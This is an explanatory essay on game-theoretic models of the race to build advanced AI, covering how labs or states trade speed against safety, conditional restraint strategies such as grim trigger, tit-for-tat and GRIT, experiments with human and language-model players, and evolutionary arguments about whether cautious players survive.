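A research share of 0.06 per cent maximizes the three labs' joint payoff, but the labs would not keep to it voluntarily. If they all did, the race would last 69 months and each lab's payoff would be more than three times what it gets from racing.

Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. The labs as a group gain from further delay as long as V is above the discount rate r, which is 0.25 per cent a month. A single lab counts only 1/N of the hazard that its own speed adds. A month's delay costs it r in discounting and also κπ(N − 1)/N in lost chances of winning, where π is the prize's share of the industry's value. It therefore accepts the delay only if

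V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

which is 8.3 per cent in the example. At the pace that is best for the group, V is only 0.25 per cent, so each lab wants to speed up. If one lab broke the pledge and moved to 10 per cent research, the risk of catastrophe would rise from 6 to 25 per cent, but the lab's own payoff would go up by about two thirds.

These figures describe a scenario, because Gan set κ, the strength of a head start's effect on the market, at the value that makes racing labs choose 50 per cent research, and didn't measure it. Each lab also picks one research share for the whole race, so nobody can punish a lab that breaks its word.

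### What the remaining firm does when the other stops

A lab in Gan's model can slow down but never quits. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance at the same speed, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so the danger ends when the last firm stops, and both firms can keep earning from what they have built.

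Once one firm has stopped, the other compares the rate at which its profits would grow if it went further with the rate at which disaster would strike and end those profits. It stops when the rate of disaster is at least as high as the rate of growth. The same comparison for two firms that are level gives a threshold. If the first firm stops at the threshold, the other stops immediately. If the first firm stops earlier, the other typically carries on for a while and takes the lead, but never goes past the threshold.

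In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm earns a share of a prize, and both the share and the prize grow with its technology. With one set of values they plot, both firms stop after about 3.5 units of time, and the chance that disaster has struck by then is 78 per cent. If a one-sided limit makes one firm stop at 1, the other continues only until about 2.3, because it gains less from pulling further ahead of a rival that has stopped. The chance of disaster falls to 54 per cent, but the firm that stopped early has fallen behind and would have done better to stop later.

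The remaining firm must also see that its rival has stopped. If the news arrives too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

### Leaders and laggards

The rival's response may also depend on whether it is ahead or behind. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, where two states each pause or race towards superintelligence, the payoff of state i, facing state j, is

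P(i wins) · [s_i − (1 − s_i)C] + P(i loses) · [s_j(1 − W) − (1 − s_j)C],

where s is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, C is the cost of a catastrophe relative to a safe win, and W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser of a safe race gets nothing.

In the "Subversion" case, one state, the frontrunner, would beat the other, the laggard, nine times in ten at equal pace, W is 1 and C is 2. Winning by racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55, and losing to a racer is worth −0.3. Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much racing helps. With σ at 0.1, the frontrunner's chance of winning is 67 per cent if only the laggard races and 98 per cent if only the frontrunner does. This gives the following matrix, with the frontrunner's payoff first:

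| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontrunner pauses** | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.57, 0.18 |
| **Frontrunner races** | 0.54, −0.27 | 0.47, −0.22 |

The frontrunner therefore pauses while the laggard races, and each does better than if both raced. A binding limit on the laggard would lower its payoff by 0.08 and raise the frontrunner's by 0.33, so the frontrunner could in principle compensate the laggard for stopping.

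This result depends on two assumptions. First, a state that pauses in this model can still win, and always wins safely, so the pause is closer to very careful development than to a halt. Second, racing must not help the laggard too much. If σ is 0.05 and the frontrunner would still win nine times in ten at equal pace, its chance of winning falls to 31 per cent when it pauses and the laggard races. The frontrunner then does better to race as well, and mutual racing is the only equilibrium.

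In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can lose even more by restraining itself when everyone knows everyone's capability, because the team with the highest score is certain to win. Suppose e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. It would normally choose a safety level of 0.2, which is just enough to stay in front. If it commits to full safety instead, the second team can choose a level just under 0.8 and always win. The leader then gets nothing, though the chance of disaster falls from 80 to about 20 per cent.

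In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race in which the size of the lead can change. Two states gain technical knowledge over time, partly by luck. In each period, a state can wait or use the technology, and a state that uses it can choose a version that is more powerful but less well understood. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard waits unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. When the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is not far behind, the laggard cuts corners on safety, and the danger falls if it catches up.

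This suggests that limiting the leader's speed could be risky if it gave a hopeless laggard a chance, but only if the two were bitter enemies. Stafford and colleagues point out that the United Kingdom would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with an American weapon, whereas Russia might. A leader may also have a reason to reject a limit, because using a risky technology early could forestall a laggard that would use it more recklessly.

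### When safety measures make players less careful

People may take more risks with a technology when it becomes safer, which is called risk compensation. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, this can partly cancel or reverse the benefit of a safety improvement. After a small improvement, a state may use a powerful version of the technology that it would otherwise have left alone. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the total risk. That level is lower for very hostile states, because they were already willing to take the risk.

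Gan finds a partial version of the same effect. If every lab has to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5, the labs raise their research from 50 to 75 per cent. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4 per cent. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies agreed to safety controls and audits but not to any limit on speed. In the model, such an agreement can reduce the risk but does not slow the race.

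A weak limit on one party can also make its rivals less cautious, while a strict limit makes them more cautious. In an example calculated with Gan's formula for q(p), four labs compete for a prize of 6B, which is below the threshold of 8B. If a mild limit on one lab raises each rival's chance of winning from 25 to 27 per cent, the rivals gain slightly more from speed. If the restrained lab drops out of contention, each rival's chance rises to 33 per cent, and the rivals gain less from speed than they did with no limit. These changes in the gain are about 1 per cent or less, so their direction has little practical importance in this example.

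### The assumptions that drive the disagreement

The loser's payoff strongly affects how a rival responds. In the matrix above, the laggard would join the pause if the loser of a safe race received at least 36 per cent of the value of winning. In Gan's example, if the prize went to a random lab regardless of speed, the labs would cut their research from 50 to 0.33 per cent without any agreement, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 per cent.

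The outcome also depends on how much of the danger each player takes into account. If each of Gan's labs counted all the hazard from its own research instead of a third, the risk would fall to 33 per cent even with the contest for the prize unchanged. The prize and the neglected hazard reinforce each other, so how much of the gap between racing and a common rule is attributed to each depends on which is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent in a version where the race has only a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe.

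More rivals usually make matters worse. In Gan's model, each lab puts 11 per cent of its computing power into research when there are two labs, 50 per cent when there are three, and 95 per cent, the most the model allows, when there are four. Part of this increase comes from assuming that the total danger at a given speed stays the same however many labs there are, so each lab's share of it shrinks as more join. If each new lab instead adds its own full hazard, labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

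A large lead can encourage caution if the leader can keep it without racing. If nobody can get ahead, the race may stop. Gan shows that if every lab published its findings at once, they would all slow to the pace best for the group, since none could gain an advantage and each would feel the full effect of its research on the shared danger. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, so publication would remove only part of the incentive to race.

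### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the view that the race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma. They doubt that the winner would gain decisive power, partly because a country that is behind can steal the leader's model, train its own model on the leader's outputs, or sabotage the leader's data centres.

They add that the rival's choice isn't fixed, because a country that races may convince its opponent that restraint is hopeless and so cause the race it feared. In July 2025 they argued that states were not yet in a real race to AGI, citing modest government investment, the movement of researchers between countries, and the open release of many leading models. This evidence is now well over a year old. They also don't say what a country should do if its opponent is certain to race, the situation that most worries their critics.

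Abraham and colleagues, whose one-off race can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, add a complication, which is that countries also earn something from AI along the way. Let G be the expected gain from accelerating alone minus the added danger. If the chance that AGI arrives in any one round is a, and each country sticks to one pace until then, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

G · a/(1 − a) < C − F,

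where C is now a country's income in a round without AGI if both hold back, and F is its income if it accelerates alone.

Interim income can therefore change which game the countries are playing. If G is 1, a one-off race is a prisoner's dilemma. But with a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, restraint becomes stable if holding back earns just over 0.11 more per round, perhaps because acceleration is expensive. If G is −1, the danger is great enough to sustain restraint in a one-off race, but at the same odds of AGI, restraint fails in a repeated race if accelerating alone earns more than about 0.11 extra per round, for example because customers pay more for the newest models.

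Firms' incentives may also change as the technology advances. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger is small at first compared with the profits from going further, and a firm wants to continue even if its rival stops. Later, when the danger has grown enough, each firm wants to stop as long as the other does. A firm that stops alone in the early stage is therefore likely to be overtaken, but if it stops in the later stage it could expect its rival to follow.

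## Restraint that depends on what the rival does

Most of the races described so far happen once, or have each player choose a single pace for the whole race. But rivals often meet repeatedly, which lets a player hold back now and race later if its rival takes advantage. This conditional restraint can change the rival's behaviour because the rival has something to lose.

### The threat to start racing

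In one version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, A and B each get 3 in a round if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If A always holds back, B does best by racing every round, so B gets 5 each time and A gets 0. Repeating the game doesn't help A, because B's choice in one round doesn't affect what A does later.

Now suppose A holds back until B races, and from then on always races. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight B gives to a payoff that comes one round later. It is low if B is impatient or if the contest is likely to end soon. B has two main options:

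- Holding back in every round is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ).
- Racing is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, which equals 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Holding back is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

So if B is perfectly patient but thinks the contest has an even chance of ending after each round, the threat is just strong enough.

Conditional restraint also carries fairly little risk for A. If B races regardless, A gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each round after that, a total of one point less than if it had raced from the start. Under unconditional restraint, A would lose that point in every round.

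However, the threat fails if both players know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to hold back in that round, so a threat about it cannot deter racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The threat is also weaker if one side expects to win the whole contest soon, since δ is then low. Even when both players are patient, mutual restraint is possible but not certain, because racing is still the best response if each expects the other to race forever.

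### Slow detection

The calculation assumes that A learns of B's move immediately and can respond in the next round. Suppose instead that B can race for L rounds before A responds. B then gets 5 for L rounds and 1 afterwards, so holding back is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ^L) + δ^L, or

δ^L ≥ 0.5.

With L = 1 this is the earlier condition, δ ≥ 0.5. With L = 3, δ must be at least 0.79, and with L = 12 it must be at least 0.94. If δ is 0.9, the threat works only if A can respond within six rounds. A detection lag also increases what A can lose by offering restraint, because A may get 0 for L rounds before it finds out that B was racing. Inspections and other ways of shortening the lag are valuable largely because they reduce these two effects.

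### Tit-for-tat and mistakes

A player using tit-for-tat holds back in the first round and then copies whatever its rival did in the previous round. This punishes racing less harshly than a grim trigger does, because a rival that has raced once can restore mutual restraint by holding back for one round while the other player retaliates. The rival gets 5 in the round it races and 0 in the next, instead of 3 in each, so tit-for-tat deters it only if δ is at least 2/3.

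A milder punishment is useful because players make mistakes. A company might take a rival's routine product update for a breach. With a grim trigger, one such mistake ends restraint forever. With tit-for-tat on both sides, A races in response to the imagined breach, B copies A in the next round while A returns to restraint, and the two take turns racing. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second mistake may restore restraint or turn the alternation into mutual racing. If both players have the same small chance of a mistake in every round, in the long run they spend a quarter of the time in each of the four outcomes and average only 2.25 points. The long-run average is the same however small the chance is, but it takes longer to reach when mistakes are rarer.

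One remedy is to forgive some of the rival's apparent breaches. With these payoffs, forgiving more than one in three makes an occasional breach worthwhile for a patient rival. Such a rival gains 2 points by racing once, then loses 3 in the next round if it returns to restraint and meets retaliation. Forgiving one breach in three reduces the expected loss to 2 points, which equals the gain.

### Pacing two AI firms

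Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, apply conditional restraint to AI. In their earlier model, a firm that stopped could not restart, so it had no way to threaten its rival. In the new model, two firms can change speed whenever they like, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research raises the safe level of capability at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. Neither firm is in danger as long as the more advanced one stays at or below that level. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the risk may grow as the gap widens.

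"Pacing" means that the firms move at speed g and stay exactly at the safe level. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability grows. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both pace. A firm that slows to g while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress hurts it whether or not it slows.

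The outcome depends on how these two amounts compare with the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster at which endless racing would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual, changing rate. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two amounts are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | If rivals see all progress at once | If rivals see only deployed models |
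|---|---|---|
| Low (below 0.5) | Racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not | Pacing fails however short the lag |
| Intermediate (0.5 to 1) | Racing and pacing are both equilibria | Pacing can last if the lag is short enough |
| High (above 1) | Pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not | Pacing can last whatever the lag |

With an effective hazard of 0.9 and the example's discount rate, pacing forever is worth 0.40 to each firm per unit of its current profit, and racing forever about 0.34. Both firms would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. Suppose one firm is slightly ahead and has just reached the safe level. If the other firm will join it in pacing after catching up, the leader does best to slow down first. If the other firm will race regardless, the leader gets slightly more by racing on (0.3448) than by slowing down until its rival catches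 up (0.3396).

The threat of renewed racing can support pacing in the intermediate range. Each firm paces as long as both have always paced, and races forever once either has raced. If each firm sees the other's progress immediately, the threat works whenever both prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing. In the simple repeated game, this is the case where the lag L is zero, so δ^L is 1 and neither firm gains anything before the punishment begins.

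AI companies, however, often have internal models more advanced than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see each other's models only when they are deployed, after a fixed lag L. A firm that cheats can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap because both firms are then at full speed.

The longest lag pacing can tolerate depends heavily on the danger. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9 beyond the safe level, the model's formulas give a limit of 0.61 times the time a racing firm takes to advance by one unit of capability. If the hazard is 0.6, the limit is only 0.09 times that period. If the hazard is above 1, a firm prefers to pace alongside a pacing rival even if the rival would never discover a breach. But with any deployment lag, mutual racing is still a Nash equilibrium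 even when the hazard is high, so danger alone does not guarantee restraint.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm then gives up less by keeping to the safe pace. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. Starting late makes restraint harder. If the leading firm is already far beyond the safe level, it would lose so much growth and face so much danger while waiting for safety research to catch up that it prefers to keep racing. The model also assumes both firms know where the safe level is. If they disagreed, one firm's pacing would look to the other like a breach, and the result could resemble tit-for-tat with mistakes.

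### Small steps that invite a reply

Fudenberg and Koh's intermediate range contains both a good equilibrium and a bad one. Tit-for-tat can't move two firms that are already racing from the bad one to the good one, because each firm copies the other's last move and so both keep racing.

In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a solution to the same problem in the nuclear arms race. He called it GRIT, for Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction. One side announces that it will take a series of conciliatory steps and invites the other to respond in kind. It then takes the first steps on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything. Each step should be easy to verify and small enough that the first side can still defend itself. If the other side reciprocates, the steps get bigger. If it takes advantage, the first side retaliates in proportion and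 then returns to the plan.

GRIT differs from unconditional restraint because its larger steps depend on how the rival responds. It also differs from tit-for-tat because the first side takes several steps without waiting for a reply, and announces them so that the rival doesn't mistake them for weakness or accident.

Small steps might help, as shown by a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each side chooses how much to hold back and payoffs vary in proportion. Suppose both sides are racing and A holds back by one tenth. If B ignores this, A's payoff falls from 1 to 0.9. If B matches it, both get 1.29. A therefore risks a tenth of a point per round for a possible gain of almost three tenths. But B gets 1.4 by ignoring the step, so B does better in the short run by not matching it. B has a selfish reason to reciprocate only if it believes that A's later steps depend on what B does now.

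### Pacifists and conciliators in the laboratory

Experiments have supported the prediction that a rival will exploit unconditional restraint. In *The effectiveness of pacifist strategies in bargaining games* (Shure, Meeker and Hansford, 1965), participants competed with a simulated opponent for a shared communication channel. The opponent refused to retaliate, even when participants used electric shocks against it, and most participants continued to dominate it.

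Circumstances matter considerably, though. *The Effectiveness of a Pacifist Strategy in Conflict Resolution* (Reychler, 1979) tested eight variables that might limit violence and exploitation by a pacifist's opponent. Together they accounted for more than half of the opponents' behaviour. For instance, pacifism worked better when there was little human distance between the two sides.

Pairs of people who learn to cooperate seem to combine goodwill with retaliation. *Modes of Conflict Resolution and Stable Outcomes* (Santa-Barbara, 1971) compared pairs who settled into cooperation or conflict in games that included the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. In the cooperative pairs, one player signalled willingness to cooperate by cooperating more than the other, but also retaliated against uncooperative moves. In the pairs that ended in conflict, players signalled badly, failed to retaliate, or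 both. Since the players chose their own strategies, other differences between the pairs may explain part of the difference in outcomes.

Svenn Lindskold and other psychologists tested GRIT more directly in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly with programmed opponents in prisoner's dilemma games. They generally found that people cooperated more when the opponent announced its cooperative moves and then carried them out. A programmed opponent has no shareholders or voters who want it to stop, so these experiments test how people respond to GRIT, not whether anyone can keep it up.

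### An AI race with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment with 471 people recruited online, of whom 340 finished. Each person played a company racing against one other player. In every round, they chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. Both players then saw what the other had chosen. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

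Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 tokens, worth £2, or half that in a tie. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

From the second round on, people chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent in each of the other two. The data did not support the researchers' predictions that the 90 per cent group would play more safely than the 60 per cent group or that people's general taste for risk would affect their choices.

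The prize may help explain why the higher risk had so little effect. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. If the player also plays safe every round, they tie and the player gets 59 tokens. A player who plays unsafe once wins outright and can expect about 99 tokens, even in the 90 per cent group, while the rival's earnings fall to 8.6 tokens.

When the researchers looked for other patterns, the clearest was that people responded to their rival's last move. Among players who had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. In a model that allowed for some groups being less safe than others overall, the ratio was only about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

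The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both had played safe, players who were further behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full models (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). For players who had just played unsafe, the estimated effects were small and in the opposite direction. The experiment gives some support to the idea that unsafe conduct spreads by imitation, but only slight evidence that players who are behind take more risks.

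### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. Claude Opus 5, at 33 per cent, almost always chose the unsafe option when the maximum risk was low and almost never did when it was high.

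The AI models also differed in what predicted their choices. In statistical models of the players' choices, the rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight for humans and 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4 per cent for GPT-5-nano. A rival has no reason to reciprocate if its moves don't affect what the AI model does.

These results depend heavily on the prompt. Changing the description of a company's executive from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points in the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way. They also tested the comprehension of another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. A plausible series of moves is therefore poor evidence of strategic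 reasoning, although this test doesn't show that the seven stronger models misunderstood the game.

### From players to organisations

Laboratory games can show whether people respond as a theory predicts to incentives set by the experimenter, but not how often a company or state faces the same incentives. Participants in the AI race experiment decided alone, couldn't talk to their rivals, and played for a few pounds. They also saw each move immediately, whereas a company may not learn for months what its rival is doing.

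The biggest difference between the experiment and Fudenberg and Koh's model is that a setback in the experiment hurt only the winner, while a disaster in the model hurts both firms. That shared danger is why a firm in the model may want to pace if its rival does. The experiment leaves out this reason for restraint, so it can't be used to estimate how strongly a shared danger would affect real competitors.

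*Influence Strategies, Success, and War* (1979) examined twenty serious disputes between pairs of states in the twentieth century and classified the states' strategies as bullying, reciprocating, appeasing, or trial and error. Reciprocating was the most effective way to avoid a diplomatic defeat without going to war, especially against a bullying opponent. The sample is small, and governments that reciprocated may have been in stronger positions to begin with, but the pattern fits the theory's prediction that restraint works better when the other side knows that the restraint can end.

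## Whether constrained players survive selection

Restraint can disappear without anyone deciding to give it up. Careful companies may go bankrupt or lose their investors, and other companies may copy careless rivals that earn more. To study this, game theorists replace the two players with a population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the prisoner's dilemma describes a version in which members play one another repeatedly and those with higher payoffs multiply faster.

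Unconditional restraint does badly in such a population. The payoffs used earlier were 3 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing, 5 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. If a fraction x of the players always hold back and everyone meets at random, a restrained player earns 3x on average. A racer earns 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x, which is always more. Racers therefore take over, although the average payoff falls from 3 to 1 as they do. Restraint needs help to survive, such as a way for restrained players to find each other, or outsiders who pay them to hold back.

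### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that self-interested people do best by becoming the kind of people who keep agreements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) explains the two dispositions he compared. A straightforward maximiser always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff for itself. A constrained maximiser does its part in a fair and mutually beneficial arrangement if it expects the others to do theirs, and otherwise acts like a straightforward maximiser.

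If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximisers never do worse than other players. Two of them hold back and get 3 each, while any other pair races and gets 1 each. Unlike tit-for-tat, constrained maximisers don't need repeated meetings to achieve this, because they respond to the other player's disposition rather than its last move.

In reality, people can judge each other's dispositions only roughly, which Gauthier called being "translucent". Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, sets out Gauthier's calculation for this case. It uses these symbols:

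- Defecting against a cooperator pays 1, and being the victim pays 0.
- Mutual cooperation pays u″ and mutual non-cooperation pays u′, with 1 > u″ > u′ > 0.
- p is the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the probability that a constrained maximiser fails to recognise a straightforward one that does recognise it, and so gets exploited.
- r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.

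Both types can count on u′ as a starting point. With probability rp, a constrained maximiser meets another and they cooperate, which adds u″ − u′. With probability (1 − r)q, it meets a straightforward maximiser that exploits it, which costs it u′. Its expected payoff is therefore

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximiser gains only when it exploits somebody, so it expects

u′ + rq(1 − u′).

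The first is larger if rp(u″ − u′) > rq(1 − u′) + (1 − r)qu′. Dividing both sides by rq(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

If u″ is 2/3, u′ is 1/3 and half the population are constrained maximisers, the first term on the right is 2 and the second is 1. Successful recognition must therefore be more than three times as likely as exploitation (p/q > 3). With these values of u″ and u′, the condition simplifies to p/q > 1 + 1/r. The threshold rises to 11 if a tenth of the population are constrained maximisers and falls to just above 2 if nearly everyone is.

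This creates a tipping point. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, constrained maximisers earn more only when they make up over a third of the population. They dwindle below that share and spread above it. Gauthier's condition can therefore explain how restraint lasts where it is already common, but not how it starts among racers.

### Objections to Gauthier

Even a player disposed to keep its word would gain by breaking it once the other side has committed itself. Critics have asked what could stop a rational player from doing so, and whether anyone can reliably tell which players have this disposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier's defenders have not satisfied these critics.

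Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument may hold only for a single player entering a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone chooses a disposition at once, no player can treat r as fixed.

Uzan-Milofsky (2006) raises a more practical objection in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*. Constrained maximisers are supposed to cooperate with one another but not with cheats. But an athlete who has agreed not to take steroids, and suspects one competitor of taking them, cannot run clean against some opponents and drugged against the rest. Similarly, a company with a single release date cannot hold back against some rivals and rush against others. One reckless rival may then be enough to end its restraint towards everyone, unless the others can exclude that rival, and exclusion has drawbacks that Gauthier left out.

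According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier later decided that the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong starting point for a theory of cooperation. He thought the theory should begin with an assurance game (also called a stag hunt), in which restraint is easier to sustain.

### Frank on honesty that others can see

The economist Robert Frank argued in a 1987 article that self-interested people might choose to have a conscience, if they could, provided that others could detect it. People prefer to deal with someone who blushes when lying, and blushing is hard to control.

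A sign of honesty is useful only if dishonest companies find it too expensive to imitate. Suppose being trusted is worth 10 to a company. An honest company can open its safety tests to outsiders at a cost of 2, while a dishonest one would lose 15 by doing so, so only the honest company will open its tests. But if the dishonest company can stage convincing tests for 5, both will appear honest and outsiders won't be able to tell them apart.

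Checking whether a partner will cooperate also reduces a player's payoff. In an example from Frank's book *Passions Within Reason* (1988), two cooperators get 4 each and two defectors get 2 each. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 6 and leaves the cooperator with 0. A cooperator can give up 1 to identify other cooperators and deal only with them, which leaves it with 3. If it doesn't check, it gets on average 4 times the share of cooperators in the population, so checking is worthwhile only while that share is below three quarters. Defectors multiply when the share is higher, because cooperators stop checking, and decline when it is lower, because they can deal only with each other and get 2. The population settles at about three quarters cooperators.

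Cooperators in this example can spread even when rare, because they become more vigilant and can choose their partners. By contrast, p and q in Gauthier's model stay the same however common cheating is, and players take whatever partner they meet. A company usually can't choose its competitors, so Frank's argument applies better to its dealings with customers, staff and investors.

### How preferences evolve

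Gauthier's players choose their dispositions. In the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992, selection determines them instead. Players have different preferences, and each tries to satisfy its own. Those preferences may include more than material payoffs such as money, but a type spreads according to its material payoff.

A "reciprocator" prefers holding back with a restrained rival to exploiting it, but prefers racing to being exploited. If players can see each other's preferences, reciprocators hold back with each other and race against racers. They earn 1 + 2x on average, where x is their share of the population, while racers earn 1, so reciprocators can spread even from a very small share.

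If preferences are hidden, a reciprocator has to guess whether the other player is a reciprocator or a racer. While the share of reciprocators, x, is high enough to make holding back worth the risk, reciprocators earn 3x and racers earn 1 + 4x, so racers multiply. Eventually reciprocators expect to meet racers and begin to race too. Both types then behave alike and earn the same, so the preference for restraint may survive, but it no longer affects behavior.

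Reciprocators can survive even if they only sometimes see an opponent's type. Suppose a player sees its opponent's type with probability v, and reciprocators hold back unless they see a racer. A lone racer among them earns 5(1 − v) + v, or 5 − 4v, while they earn 3, so the racer falls behind if v is more than one half. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, explain cooperation in one-off dilemmas with a related idea, that players think others may notice if they switch to defection. With the payoffs used here, a player who expects its opponent to cooperate will not switch if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the opponent would notice in time and race too.

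*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) proved more general results for two-player games. When players can observe each other's preferences, any stable outcome must be efficient, which rules out mutual racing in a prisoner's dilemma. When preferences are hidden, any stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, and the prisoner's dilemma has only one, mutual racing. The paper also showed that every strict equilibrium, in which a player who changes its action alone does worse, is stable when preferences are hidden. Mutual restraint in a stag hunt is a strict equilibrium, so it can last even when players cannot observe each other's preferences.

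In their survey *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, Alger and Weibull (2018) conclude that selection favours pure self-interest only if preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. If similar players meet more often than chance predicts, some concern for doing one's part can spread even when other players can't see it. For example, a few players who always hold back can invade a population of racers if they meet each other more than a third of the time, because their average payoff then exceeds the racers' payoff of 1.

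These results weaken an old argument, associated with the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, that competition eliminates every firm that doesn't maximise profit. In the earlier example of two firms setting prices, a mild, visible price floor slightly raised the profit of the firm that adopted it. If there were many such pairs, the few firms with floors would earn more than the average firm and could grow. But the floor raised the rival's profit more. If investors back only the more profitable firm in each pair, the firm with the floor loses its funding. A small field of companies competing for the same capital is closer to this second case.

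### Near and distant AI supremacy

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, study selection among AI developers. Developers race in pairs through W steps towards "AI supremacy" in some domain, which carries a prize B. They also share a smaller income b each round. A safe developer pays a cost c per round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and moves at speed s > 1, but if it always cuts corners, a disaster wipes out its gains with probability p_r. Developers tend to copy others that have earned more.

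If supremacy is near, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Measured in units of B/W, the average payoffs per round are then roughly:

| | Against a safe developer | Against an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Unsafe developer** | (1 − p_r)s | (1 − p_r)s/2 |

The factor s appears because an unsafe developer finishes sooner and so earns more per round. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 1/2 is greater than (1 − p_r)s/2, which means

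p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Selection favours the type that earns more when half the population belongs to each. For the safe type this requires 1/2 + 0 > (1 − p_r)s + (1 − p_r)s/2, or

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. When the risk is between them, all developers would be better off if everyone were safe, but unsafe development spreads. In simulations, the unsafe type made up 81 per cent of the population in the long run when the risk was 75 per cent, and almost vanished when it was 90 per cent.

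Han and colleagues also included a conditionally safe type that plays tit-for-tat. In a short race it did no better than the always-safe type, because a single safe round gives an unsafe rival a lead it never loses. Safe players did even worse with more competitors, because it was more likely that at least one competitor was unsafe and would win.

When supremacy is a million steps away, the prize hardly affects the average payoff. In two simulations of such long races, again with a 75 per cent risk, the unsafe type made up only 13 and 20 per cent of the population. Conditional safety works well in these races because a developer that loses one round can match its rival for the rest. It does better than unconditional safety when outsiders rarely detect unsafe work. When they usually detect it, a developer that retaliates loses more, because anyone caught cutting corners earns nothing in that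 round. Han and colleagues infer that announcing that AGI is imminent could itself make developers less careful.

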